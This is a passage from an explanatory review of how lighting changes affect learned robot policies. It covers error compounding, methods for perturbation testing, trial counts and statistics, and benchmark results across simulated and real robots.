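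The false cue in Xing and colleagues' experiments was the viewpoint. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) similarly reports policies that rely mainly on backgrounds or textures rather than the object. Its remedy compares the actions a policy predicts with and without the object masked out of the image, then gives more weight to the object's contribution. These results make it likely that policies also use shadows and highlights as cues, but they don't show it directly. A direct test would move the shadow while leaving the object, and ideally its brightness, unchanged.

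### From features to a missed grasp

In their cube-stacking task, Jin and colleagues also measured Diffusion Policy's position error when it closed the gripper. They ran 20 trials for each kind of light and compared the position at which the policy placed each cube with the cube's true position. The percentages below are the shares of trials in which the robot completed each stage.

| Lighting | Red cube | Green cube | Blue cube |
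|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 12 mm, 80% | 13 mm, 70% | 6 mm, 70% |
| Blue part of the light halved | 16 mm, 80% | 22 mm, 40% | 13 mm, 40% |
| Right-hand lamps halved | 27 mm, 55% | 27 mm, 30% | 15 mm, 10% |
| All lamps halved | 25 mm, 50% | 19 mm, 25% | 16 mm, 20% |

Averaged over the three cubes, the error rose from 10 mm to between 17 and 23 mm. Most failures under changed light happened because the gripper closed beside the cube. The robot then went through the stacking motion with nothing in its grip. It still performed roughly the right sequence of movements, but in the wrong place.

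Halving the right-hand lamps was the most damaging change. The policy may use shading or shadows to locate the cubes, but a general disturbance of the features would explain the result equally well. With 20 trials per condition, the ranking of the three changes could be partly due to chance.

Cowling counted ten failed grips in the dim room and six in normal light, but his cameras hid most of the change in light. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and his failure labels varied between two runs of the same policy. In all 80 trials, the arm at least moved purposefully towards the ball.

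### How errors build up

A policy trained by plain imitation learns only from the situations the operator got into. A skilled operator rarely leaves the gripper 3 cm to the side of the cup, so the demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from there. One wrong movement can therefore produce an unfamiliar view, which makes another wrong movement more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 (no problem) and 1 (complete failure). In the situations the operator encountered, the policy departs from the operator's action with an average probability of $\varepsilon$. If each error affected only its own step, the total extra cost would be at most about $\varepsilon T$. But training gives no guarantee about what the policy does after its first error,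 so in the worst case every later step costs 1 as well. An error at step $t$ then costs up to $T-t+1$. If $\varepsilon$ is the same at every step, these costs add up to at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

which is of order $\varepsilon T^2$. Ross and Bagnell's general result has the same form:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\varepsilon T^2$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of the policy and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the operator. Doubling the length of a task can thus quadruple the extra cost.

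This is only an upper limit. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 100, the value for a policy that fails at every step, so it rules nothing out. The result also assumes that $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the operator's situations as they appear to the policy. If the light changes, the error rate measured on the training images no longer applies, even to the first image, before the robot has made any mistake.

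A simpler calculation shows how small error rates add up over a task. Suppose that at every step the robot has the same independent probability $p$ of making an error it can't recover from. It completes a 100-step task with probability $(1-p)^{100}$, which is about 90% if $p$ is 0.1% and about 37% if $p$ is 1%. At 50 steps a second, 100 steps take two seconds. An eight-second task has 400 steps, so even the lower error rate would give only about 67% success. A lighting change that causes one extra such error in every hundred steps might be hard to notice in a test on single images, but it could make most attempts at a task fail.

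Real robots often do better than this because they can correct many of their errors. If the robot recovers from nine errors out of ten, a 1% error rate leaves only 0.1% unrecoverable, and success returns to about 90%. Retrying also helps. A grasp that works half the time has an 87.5% chance of working at least once in three independent attempts.

However, repeated attempts under bad light may not be independent. If a shadow makes the cup appear 2 cm too far to the left, it will probably do so again on the next attempt, unless the robot gets a different view. A wrist camera may provide that view as the hand approaches, and Cowling cites simulated tests in which wrist views made VLAs more robust to lighting. The policy also has to respond to the failure. Jin and colleagues' robot had a wrist camera but kept stacking with an empty gripper.

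### Why detection accuracy is a poor guide to task success

Testing whether a network can still find objects in dim images requires no robot, but it is not enough, because a detector can pass with errors that would ruin a grasp. A common rule counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. For a cup 8 cm wide, a box of the right size can be up to 2.7 cm off to one side and still pass. Jin and colleagues' robot failed most of its stacking attempts with average errors of about 2 cm.

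In navigation, the reverse can happen. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested simulated robots on two tasks in apartments the robots had not seen before, with about 1,100 runs per task. In one, the robot had to stop within 20 cm of a given point, using a position sensor and compass to locate it. In the other, it had to find an object, such as a television, and stop within a metre of it while keeping it in view. The table gives the results for robots with an ordinary colour camera at the highest severity.

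| Condition | Detector score | Reached the point | Found the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 62.9 | 98.8% | 31.1% |
| Low light | 6.6 | 94.4% | 10.8% |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 8.0 | 33.6% | 6.8% |

In low light, the detector's score fell by nine tenths, but the robots reached the target point almost as often as before. They could drive around a chair without recognizing it, and an error of a few centimetres rarely mattered. Finding an object requires recognition, and success at that task fell by about two thirds. The detector scored slightly better with a dirty lens than in low light, but the robots reached the target point far less often. The detector's score therefore didn't predict which condition would make the point harder to reach.

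These robots had also learned by trial and error, so their training included the results of their own mistakes. This probably made them better at recovering than a policy trained only to imitate demonstrations. A depth camera, which measures distances, also helped. In low light, robots with one reached the point in 99.5% of runs and found the object in 21.6%, down from 35.6% in clear images.

More recent systems still vary widely in how well they handle low light. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven navigation systems, some that follow written directions and some that search for objects. Low light with realistic sensor noise cut success by about 29% for NaVid and 31% for PSL, which both rely on colour images alone. Success for VLFM, which builds its map from depth measurements, changed by no more than a couple of points. However, noise in the depth measurements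 cut VLFM's success rate from 50% to zero, so its tolerance of low light depended on a working depth sensor.

Jiang and colleagues also drove a real robot through a laboratory. With clear images, two of the systems each reached the goal in 25 steps. With noisy low-light images, Uni-NaVid, which uses only a colour camera, did not reach it. ETPNav, which also uses depth, reached the goal but took 50 steps, a detour that a success rate alone would not show.

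## How perturbation tests are carried out

In a perturbation test, researchers run the same policy on the same tasks from the same starting states, with and without one controlled change. If a robot drops more cups at dusk, the dim light may be the cause, but the cups may also have been in more awkward positions that evening. Researchers can isolate the effect of the light by putting the cups in the same positions for each run and changing only the lighting.

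The test compares $S(\delta)$, the success rate under the change $\delta$, with $S(0)$, the rate without the change. In *M-WAM*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in RoboTwin, a simulator with 50 tasks for two-armed robots. They multiplied image brightness by 0.3 and kept the trained policies, starting states and physics the same. Success fell by 6 to 12 percentage points across five policies.

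A simulator can restore a starting state exactly, but a person putting a ball back on a table can only come close. Even from an identical start, a trial may end differently, because policies such as Diffusion Policy begin each prediction from fresh random numbers. Each condition therefore needs more than one trial.

Researchers change the light in four ways:

| Method | What changes | Main cost | What it misses |
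|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel edits | Numbers in the finished image | Almost none | Moved shadows, reflections, the camera's response |
| Simulated lamps | Lamps in a virtual scene | Building the scene, computing time | Real materials, the camera's response |
| Generated or relit images | A photograph or recording of the real scene | Computing time, checks against a real robot | Anything the image model gets wrong |
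| Real lamps | Light in the room | Hours of robot and staff time | Lighting that nobody set up |

### Editing the pixels

With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a brightness edit adds a constant $b$ to every pixel. A contrast edit multiplies each pixel's distance from the image average $m$ by a factor $a$:

$$x'=x+b \qquad\qquad x'=a\,(x-m)+m$$

Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1.

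In an image that averages 0.5, a contrast edit with $a=0.2$ changes two patches with values of 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.51 and 0.49. The difference between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02, which is about five steps on the camera's scale of 0 to 255. A brightness test can also be partly a contrast test, because values above 1 are clipped. With $b=0.5$, the original 0.55 becomes 1.05 and clips to 1.00, while 0.45 becomes 0.95, so the original difference is halved. Two patches that both started above 0.5 would become the same white, and an edge between them would vanish.

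These edits came to robotics from other fields. DeepTest, a 2018 tool for testing the networks that steer self-driving cars, applied them to road images and checked whether the steering angle stayed about the same. ImageNet-C, a 2019 test set for image classifiers, included brightness and contrast among 15 kinds of image damage, each at five levels. In a robot test, the software edits every image during the run, so a wrong movement also affects the images the policy receives next.

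Two edits that darken an image can affect it quite differently. Wu and colleagues multiplied pixel values by 0.3, which turns the patches from 0.55 and 0.45 into 0.165 and 0.135 and keeps their ratio. By the gamma formula, the result matches an image taken with about 7% of the light at a fixed exposure, except that a real image would be noisier. Yang and colleagues instead subtracted 0.25 from the lightness of every pixel, which leaves the patches at 0.30 and 0.20. Unlike dimming a lamp, this makes the brighter patch stand out more in relative terms and turns everything that started below 0.25 pure black.

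*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) randomly changed brightness, contrast, saturation and sharpness together, by factors of up to 0.4. Combining random edits covers more cases but makes it harder to tell which edit caused a failure.

Pixel edits can also show whether a policy uses a camera at all. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) replaced every image with a black one, and success fell to nearly zero. It then blacked out only the third-person view to test how far the wrist camera could make up for the loss.

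Editing a camera image with a formula takes a few milliseconds at most and works on a real robot's camera feed as well as in a simulator. However, it can't move a shadow to the other side of a cup, because the formula uses only pixel values and has no information about the objects in the scene.

### Moving lamps in a simulator

A simulator knows where the cup is, so it can compute new shading when a lamp moves. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Plus* adds four lighting settings to it:

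- Diffuse colour is the colour of the light that surfaces scatter evenly. A red setting makes the whole scene reddish.
- Direction is the angle from which the light arrives.
- Specular strength controls the bright spots on shiny surfaces.
- Shadows are either on or off.

Guo and colleagues used a standard shading formula, the Phong model, which adds up background light, scattered light and highlights. The scattered part is

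$$I_d=k_d\,I_{\text{light}}\,\max(0,\cos\theta)$$

where $k_d$ is how strongly the surface scatters light, $I_{\text{light}}$ is the lamp's strength and $\theta$ is the angle between the lamp and the direction the surface faces. They kept the lamp 45° above the horizon, so a level table receives 71% of what a surface facing the lamp would. The side of a cup that faces away receives none of it.

In one test, the lamp's strength was drawn at random from a distribution with a mean of 1, in which about one draw in ten falls below 0.1. The lamp was also moved to a new random compass direction every three simulation steps. Lighting in homes rarely changes this way, and a policy might fail because of the jumping shadows even if it could cope with each lamp position separately.

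Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials. *LIBERO-Plus* has 10,030 altered tasks, 1,142 of which change the lighting. Fei and colleagues started with 14,000 candidates and removed those that all or nearly all of their baseline models could solve. This filtering makes differences between policies easier to see, but it also makes the average score lower than it would be under randomly chosen lighting.

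Simulated images may look convincing and still differ from a real camera's. Jin and colleagues point out that accurate light simulation needs exact shapes and calibrated materials, which robot simulators rarely have. Cowling notes that a simulator passes lighting changes directly to the policy, whereas a real camera first adjusts its exposure and white balance. A simulated drop in light may therefore be a much harsher test than the same drop in a real room.

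### Predicting failures from generated images

Image generators offer a way to start from a photograph of the real scene. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, used one to predict how often a robot would fail under new conditions without running it in them. The method has four steps:

1. An image model edits photographs from the start of ordinary trials, following a written request such as a change to blue light. It produces four versions of each, and a second model picks the best or rejects them all.
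2. The policy's own network turns each edited image into features. The software measures how far these lie from the features of the most similar ordinary images.
3. A threshold separates normal distances from abnormal ones. Majumdar and colleagues set it so that the share of ordinary images above it matched the policy's ordinary failure rate, about 35%.
4. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images below the threshold. If 80 of 100 blue-lit images lay above it, the prediction would be 20%.

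More than 500 trials on a real robot tested the predictions for two policies under twelve changes, including red, green and blue light, new table colours, a person standing close by and a different table height. The rank correlation between predicted and measured success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, where 1 would mean the same order. The predictions were off by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points, respectively. Each change had about 20 real trials, so the measured rates were uncertain by roughly 10 points, which may explain part of the error.

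This is a useful way to choose which conditions to test first. The evidence on lighting is more limited than it appears from the totals, because only three of the twelve changes involved light, and all three were changes of colour. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their edits left the shadows unchanged, whereas a real change of lighting would alter them. They also edited each camera's image separately, so the two views of a scene could be inconsistent.

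Later work generates the whole trial as video. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) edited the first image and let the policy act inside a video model, which produced the next images in response to each movement. For one policy, predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86 across kinds of change, but that figure comes from only a handful of points, and the predicted rates were lower than the real ones. The team changed backgrounds, distracting objects and the object to pick up, but not the lighting.

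Higher correlations between predicted and real results have been reported, but not in tests of lighting. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a video model's predicted success rates for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. The model predicted outcomes from the first image and the actions each policy had already chosen, so it could not show which actions a policy would choose under different lighting. *RoboWorld* (2026) lets the policy react to each generated image, and its ranking of eight policies closely matched a real-world leaderboard after 100 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor. But it started from the leaderboard's own scenes, so it compared policies rather than lighting conditions.

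Testers can also relight a recording, which keeps the objects and movements the same. In *RoHIL* (2026), relighting 8,000 steps from one camera took 6.8 hours with one program and 48.6 hours with another that gave slightly steadier video. The faster program needs about three seconds per image, which is far too slow to use while a robot is moving. A tester can still feed the relit recording to the policy and see whether it chooses different movements, but the recording can't show how the robot would recover from a mistake.

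### Changing the lamps in a real room

Only a test with real lamps includes the camera, the materials and the robot's own shadow. The tester sets up the lamps, measures the light, runs a block of trials, and repeats the process with different lamps.

One lux reading is not enough to describe the light. Cowling measured at six points before each block and found that the drop in illuminance between his two conditions ranged from 7.7-fold to 13.6-fold, depending on the position and the pair of blocks. Jin and colleagues took three readings from each of four directions at the centre of their box before each recording session.

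It is hard to change only one property of the lighting at a time. In one setup, four lamps around the box gave 330 lx, but the front lamp alone gave 82 lx, so switching from light on all sides to light from one side also cut the illuminance to a quarter. To test direction alone, a tester would have to turn up the remaining lamp until it gave 330 lx.

Matching coloured lamps by lux would be a mistake, because a lux meter weights each colour by the sensitivity of the human eye, which is low for blue. All eight lamps gave 335 lx in green but only 72 lx in blue, yet a camera has separate blue pixels that may still receive plenty of light.

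The main burden of these tests is time. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* used six settings of a programmable lamp panel and ran 20 trials for every combination of task, light and training method, about 1,000 in all. Cowling's blocks of ten trials started about 12 minutes apart. At that pace, 1,000 trials would take 20 hours without a break.

Tests in simulation can be misleading about whether a remedy works on a real robot. Yang and colleagues tested Zero-DCE, a program that brightens dark images before they reach the policy. When they darkened simulated images by editing pixels, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 74% of trials with Zero-DCE and 44% without it. When they dimmed the simulated lamps, it succeeded in 57% with Zero-DCE and 41% without. On the real robot in dimmer side light, the advantage disappeared, with success rates of 20% with Zero-DCE and 23% without.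 Even in normal light, the real robot succeeded in only 10% of trials with Zero-DCE, a problem that neither darkening test in simulation would have revealed.

### Severity

A test also needs a scale for the size of the change. The clearest scales use a quantity that another laboratory can reproduce, such as the constant $b$, the factor $a$, the lamp's angle or the illuminance. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the colour of simulated light by a factor between 0.4 and 1.8, drawn once per trial. Testing several fixed values in this range would show whether a policy's performance declines gradually or drops suddenly.

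*LIBERO-Plus* grades a task's difficulty by how many of four reference models solved it, from level 1 if all four did to level 5 if none did. The levels are useful for comparing similar models, but a level 5 task isn't necessarily darker than a level 4 task. The levels would also change with a different set of reference models.

Lighting changes can't be measured on the same scale as other kinds of change. Fei and colleagues moved the camera around the scene by 15° to 75° and concluded that VLAs tolerate new lighting better than new viewpoints. A test with smaller camera movements and harsher lighting might have found the opposite. Xie and colleagues' finding that lighting was one of the easier factors on a real robot may also depend on the size of the changes they tested.

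It helps to report how much the recorded image changed as well as how much the lighting changed. Measured in lux, Cowling's drop in room light would look far more severe than the dimming in Yang and colleagues' real-robot test, but his images darkened less.

### Measuring the loss

Researchers report the loss either as a drop in percentage points or as the share of performance the policy retained:

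$$D=S(0)-S(\delta)\qquad\qquad R=\frac{S(\delta)}{S(0)}$$

$D$ and $R$ can rank policies differently. In Cowling's trials, ACT went from five successes to four and SmolVLA from two to one. Both dropped by 10 points, but ACT retained 80% of its successes and SmolVLA only 50%. Each policy lost a single trial, so neither measure means much here, but the same arithmetic applies to large tests. A weak policy has few points to lose, which makes $D$ look small, while $R$ becomes unstable when $S(0)$ is low. For example, Yang and colleagues' robot with Zero-DCE had an $R$ of 200% in poor light because its success rate rose from 10% to 20%. Reporting the success rates with and without the perturbation avoids the problem.

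Neither measure records what else the robot did. A robot that puts the cup in the sink and knocks over a glass on the way counts as successful. Li and colleagues therefore also report the share of trials that succeed without a collision:

$$H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i\,(1-C_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of trials, $G_i$ is 1 if the robot completed the task in trial $i$ and 0 if not, and $C_i$ is 1 if there was a collision and 0 if not. They count a collision if any other object moves by more than 1 cm or turns by more than 0.1 radians (about 6°), or if the robot keeps pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. If 70 of 100 trials succeed but 15 of those include a collision, $H$ is 55%. If a lighting change left success at 70% but lowered $H$, more of the successful trials would include collisions, which would matter a great deal for a household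 robot.

### Average light and worst light

Guo and colleagues define robustness as average performance over random changes. A buyer can use this average to estimate how often the robot will work, if the random changes resemble those in the buyer's home. But the average can be high even if the robot nearly always fails at one lamp position.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, searched for such positions. They added a simulated spot of light whose strength at distance $d$ from its centre is

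$$L=I\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

with an adjustable position, radius $\sigma$ and intensity $I$. The search program tries ten settings, runs the policy under each and notes how far its movements depart from normal, with a large bonus if the task fails. It then draws the next ten settings closer to the most harmful ones, for 50 rounds in total. Limits on the intensity prevent it from simply making the image all white or all black.

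The table gives failure rates averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks. UniVLA is a VLA that learned partly from videos without recorded robot commands.

| Policy | Normal light | Random light | Worst light found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 38% | 63% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 26% | 48% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 12.5% | 34.5% |
| π0.5 | 4% | 5% | 12% |

Random lighting made almost no difference to π0.5, but the search found lighting settings under which it failed three times as often as normal. The gap between random and searched lighting was even larger for UniVLA, so a test that used only random lighting would have missed most of the effect.

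The search doesn't show how often a home would have such a light, or guarantee that no worse one exists. It can also flag a setting where the policy failed by chance rather than because of the light. If a search runs a policy once under each of 500 settings, and the policy fails 4% of the time regardless of lighting, about 20 settings will produce a failure by chance. A tester should therefore repeat the worst setting with fresh trials before reporting its failure rate. On a real robot, 500 trials would take about ten hours at Cowling's pace, so it makes sense to search in simulation and then set up the few worst cases with real lamps.

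### One change or several

Changing one factor at a time shows which one caused a failure, but in homes several factors usually change together. In the evening, for example, the light gets dimmer, yellower and more uneven, and the camera adds noise or blur as it compensates.

Fei and colleagues offer a way to check whether two changes are worse together than their separate effects suggest. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure is a covariance, which simplifies to

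$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

$\Delta$ is zero if each change removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of trials normally, 60% in dim light and 45% with the camera turned. It keeps two thirds of its successes in dim light and half with the camera turned, so with both changes it should keep a third, for a success rate of 30%. If the tester measures only 15%, $\Delta$ is about −0.03, and the negative sign means that the two changes together reduce success more than their separate effects predict.

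The number of lighting combinations grows quickly. Five brightness levels, four lamp directions and three colours make 60 conditions, or 1,200 trials if each condition is run 20 times. One compromise is to test each change alone and then a few combinations that occur in real rooms, such as a single yellowish lamp at one side.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of trials in normal light and 50% in dim light, a measured drop of 20 points. With $n$ trials in each condition, the 95% margin of error for the drop is roughly

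$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{n}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}}$$

| Trials per condition | Successes, normal and dim | Margin | Plausible true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 and 5 | ±42 points | 22-point gain to 62-point drop |
| 20 | 14 and 10 | ±30 points | 10-point gain to 50-point drop |
| 100 | 70 and 50 | ±13 points | 7-point to 33-point drop |

The formula is crude for ten trials, but better methods lead to the same conclusion. Tests with 10 or 20 trials cannot rule out that the policy works better in dim light, and only the test with 100 trials shows that it works worse.

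A tester can also choose the number of trials based on the smallest drop in success rate that matters. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 70% to 50% requires about 93 trials per condition. A fall from 70% to 60% requires about 356, because halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. At Cowling's pace, the two tests would take about 4 and 14 hours.

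Simulation allows many more trials, but small differences can still be uncertain. Wu and colleagues ran 10,000 trials for each policy. In low light, their M-WAM policy's success rate was 0.65 percentage points higher than the runner-up's, but the margin of error is about 0.9 points if the two sets of trials are treated as independent. Testers may also run only part of a large benchmark. Hugging Face's *LIBERO-plus* documentation recommends 400 trials, which can cover at most 4% of the roughly 10,000 altered tasks. If those trials were spread evenly, only about 45 would involve changed lighting.

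Using the same starting positions in both conditions can help, because some positions are harder than others. Cowling's outcomes matched across the two light levels in 29 of 40 pairs, compared with about 24 expected by chance. When trials are paired this way, the analysis should count how many pairs switched from success to failure and how many switched the other way.

Networks trained the same way can perform differently, so running more trials with one doesn't show how another would do. Yang and colleagues trained each simulated policy three times from different random starting points. On one group of tasks under simulated lamps, Diffusion Policy averaged 28% success, with a standard deviation of 9 points across the three copies. A laboratory that trained only one copy could easily have reported 20% or 37%.

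### Order, blinding and exposure

If all the normal-light trials come first, anything that changes over the day can be mistaken for an effect of the lamps. The motors warm up, the daylight shifts, and the person placing the ball gets better at it. In Cowling's normal condition, the workspace illuminance rose from 477 lx in the first block to 556 lx in the last. Interleaving reduces this problem by having the tester switch between conditions every few trials in a random order. Programmable lamps and blackout curtains make this easy.

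Blinding means the person judging a trial doesn't know its condition. This is difficult when the condition is a dark room, but a scale under the basket can record whether the ball arrived. For outcomes that need judgement, a second person can score video from a separate infrared camera with its own lamp, as long as the robot's cameras filter out infrared. In a comparison of policies, a script can choose which one runs next and hide its name from the person placing the ball.

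A thorough study would run the policy under three conditions: normal light with exposure locked at the training value, dim light with the same locked exposure, and dim light with automatic exposure. If the policy fails only in dim light with locked exposure, automatic exposure is compensating for the change in light. If it fails in dim light with either setting, the cause may be noise, blur or moved shadows, which a brighter exposure doesn't remove.

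### A checklist for a reportable test

- **Policy:** its name and version, the number of demonstrations and of separately trained copies, and the light during recording.
- **Task:** the starting positions, the time limit and the exact definition of success.
- **Change:** the formula and constants for a pixel edit, every lamp setting for a simulator, the model and written request for generated images, or the position, colour and lux readings at several points for real lamps.
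- **Images:** average brightness, contrast and colour saturation from each camera, during training and in every test condition.
- **Camera:** exposure mode, shutter time, gain, white balance, focus and flicker filter. Cowling warns that these can reset without notice when someone reconnects the camera, so testers should read them before and after each block.
- **Trials:** the number per condition, decided in advance, the order in which they ran, and what the scorer knew.
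- **Results:** successes and trials for every condition, with a margin of error for the difference.
- **Failures:** the step at which each failed trial went wrong, and every collision, including those in successful trials.
- **Worst case:** the most harmful setting, how many settings the search tried, and the result of fresh trials at that setting.
- **Data:** the images and the outcome of every trial, so that others can check the scoring.

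## What the tests have found in simulation and on real robots

When the lighting changes, some policies fail almost every task, while others perform almost as well as before. Simulated tests show this range most clearly because they compare many policies over thousands of trials. Tests on real robots are far smaller, often with 10 or 20 trials per condition, but some of them test dimming separately from side light and colour, which the broadest simulated test does not.

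### Ten policies under simulated lamps

Changes in lighting appeared to be among the most harmful in an early benchmark, *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024). Pumacay, Singh and colleagues tested five policies on 20 simulated tasks, altering 14 properties of the tasks. Success fell most when they changed the lighting, the colour of the target object or the number of distracting objects.

*LIBERO-Plus* later compared ten VLAs under seven kinds of change. Most were models that other laboratories had already trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. For the first round, Fei and colleagues generated 2,000 tasks with changed lighting. The last column of the table shows the results when they instead moved the third-person camera, which is not mounted on the arm.

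| Policy | Normal | Changed light | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 29.4% | 0.3% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 31.0% | 4.0% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 4.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 16.8% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 73.0% | 66.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 15.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 59.7% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 87.9% | 58.3% |
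| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all task groups | 97.6% | 91.6% | 57.9% |

Changes in lighting lowered success rates by between 6 and 72 percentage points. OpenVLA's rate fell the most, although its developers had listed lighting among the changes that existing policies can handle. A policy's success rate in normal light did not reliably predict the size of its drop. UniVLA and π0 started within a point of each other, but UniVLA lost 36 points and π0 lost fewer than 15.

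Fei and colleagues think the wrist camera explains much of the difference. OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points with a wrist camera and 27 without one. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which use only the third-person view, lost between 50 and 72. In the masking experiment, three policies still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of trials when the third-person image was completely black, so the wrist view alone was enough for a large share of the tasks. Fei and colleagues conclude that new lighting mainly alters the third-person image, while the close-up wrist view stays fairly stable.

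The masking experiment doesn't establish that last step, because it removed one camera's view and left the lighting in the other's unchanged. In Cowling's dim room, the wrist camera's image darkened more than the front camera's. A direct test would change the lighting in one camera's images at a time.

The wrist camera can't be the whole explanation either. Without a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 68% of trials under changed light, while the original OpenVLA, which also uses only the third-person view, succeeded in 4%. OpenVLA-OFT started from OpenVLA's trained network, but the two differ in how they output movements and in their later training, so one or both of these differences probably matter a great deal.

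### What a single lighting score hides

*LIBERO-Plus* gives each policy a single lighting score that combines changes in colour, direction, highlights and shadows. Its two rounds of testing suggest that the score depends on the mix of these changes. Fei and colleagues removed the easiest tasks after the first round, which should have lowered scores in the second. All ten policies' camera scores fell, but their lighting scores rose. Nora's rose from 31.0% to 45.7%, and UniVLA's from 59.1% to 69.0%.

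This is probably because Fei and colleagues also evened out the number of tasks of each type. If the first round contained many tasks with an especially harmful type of lighting, evening out the numbers would have reduced their share. Two laboratories could therefore test "lighting" in the same simulator and get quite different results for the same policy.

The published examples of failures suggest that shadows are one harmful type of lighting change. In one, a lamp in a new position casts shadows and the robot misjudges where the target is. The examples don't show how often this happened.

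An average over tasks can also be misleading. One of LIBERO's four task groups varies the arrangement of the objects, and another varies the objects themselves. Under changed light in the final benchmark, UniVLA succeeded in 97% of the first group and 26% of the second, while π0-FAST succeeded in 37% and 71%. A manufacturer that tested only one of these groups could reach the wrong conclusion about which policy copes better with lighting.

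### Newer policies

Results from 2026 still vary widely, though some policies lost almost no performance. Wu and colleagues compared several world-action models, which learn to predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. The table combines their results on LIBERO and *LIBERO-Plus* with those from their brightness test in RoboTwin.

| Policy | LIBERO, normal | LIBERO-Plus, changed light | RoboTwin, normal | RoboTwin, darkened |
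|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 28.6% | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 78.2% | 91.8% | 80.5% |
| M-WAM | 98.3% | 94.3% | 93.1% | 87.0% |
| ImageWAM | 98.4% | 98.1% | 93.4% | 86.4% |

All four policies scored within one percentage point of each other on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. Under changed light, ImageWAM succeeded more than three times as often as LingBot-VA. LingBot-VA's weakness extended beyond lighting, since its success rate averaged only 22.6% over all seven kinds of change.

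In RoboTwin, however, LingBot-VA lost only 7 points when the images became darker. The training data may explain the smaller drop. For *LIBERO-Plus*, M-WAM learned only from the original LIBERO demonstrations, and the benchmark is designed to test policies trained that way. The RoboTwin training data included scenes with randomized conditions, and RoboTwin's randomization covers lighting. Another possible reason is that darkening every pixel by the same factor leaves the shadows in place, whereas *LIBERO-Plus* moves them. The results can't separate the two explanations.

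Li and colleagues found no loss of performance in RoboPRO, their simulated benchmark of household and office tasks. They trained three VLAs (π0, π0.5 and X-VLA) on 16,000 demonstrations. In each lighting trial, they changed the colour of the light and switched directional light and shadows on or off. They also tested slight blur, small random shifts of the image, and all three changes together.

Average success across these visual changes rose from 65% to 69% for π0.5, from 50% to 53% for π0 and from 41% to 44% for X-VLA. Only π0.5 has separate published results for each change, and its success under changed lighting alone was at or slightly above its normal level.

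Changing the lighting probably didn't improve the policies. These results come from 12 tasks. At the standard 40 trials per task, each condition would have 480 trials, and a measured change would have a margin of error of about 6 points. A small measured gain could therefore be due to chance, and the true effect could be a loss of a few points.

X-VLA also had collisions in 30% of trials under the visual changes, up from 26%. Its rate of success without a collision rose by only one percentage point, compared with three for success overall. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it shows that success and collisions can rise together. Extra objects on the work surface had a much clearer effect, raising the collision rate across the full set of tasks from 9–15% to 32–45%, depending on the policy.

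Liu and colleagues also found that random lighting had little effect on π0.5, but the policy's failure rate tripled when they searched for the most harmful lighting. RoboPRO also used random settings, so it may have missed rare but harmful lighting conditions.

### Changed light and moved cameras

Moving the camera usually hurts performance more than changing the lighting. Across the ten policies in *LIBERO-Plus*, performance fell by an average of 62 points when the camera moved and 30 points when the lighting changed. Rearranging the objects lowered performance about as much as new lighting (30 points), and changing the background lowered it somewhat less (23 points).

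Some of the camera movements in *LIBERO-Plus* were large, but small ones can also hurt performance. Wu and colleagues raised the cameras by only 5 cm, about as far as a knock or a careless adjustment might move them. Four of their five policies lost 39 to 57 points, compared with 7 to 12 points when the images were darkened. The fifth, M-WAM, lost about 6 points in each test. Besides the images, M-WAM receives the three-dimensional position of every pixel, which the software recalculated after the cameras moved.

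In 2023, Xie and colleagues found the same order on a real robot. Its success rates are consistent with 22 successes in 24 trials in normal light, 20 under new lighting and 11 after the camera was turned. If there were 24 trials in each condition, the robot failed only two more times under new lighting than in normal light, a difference that could easily be chance.

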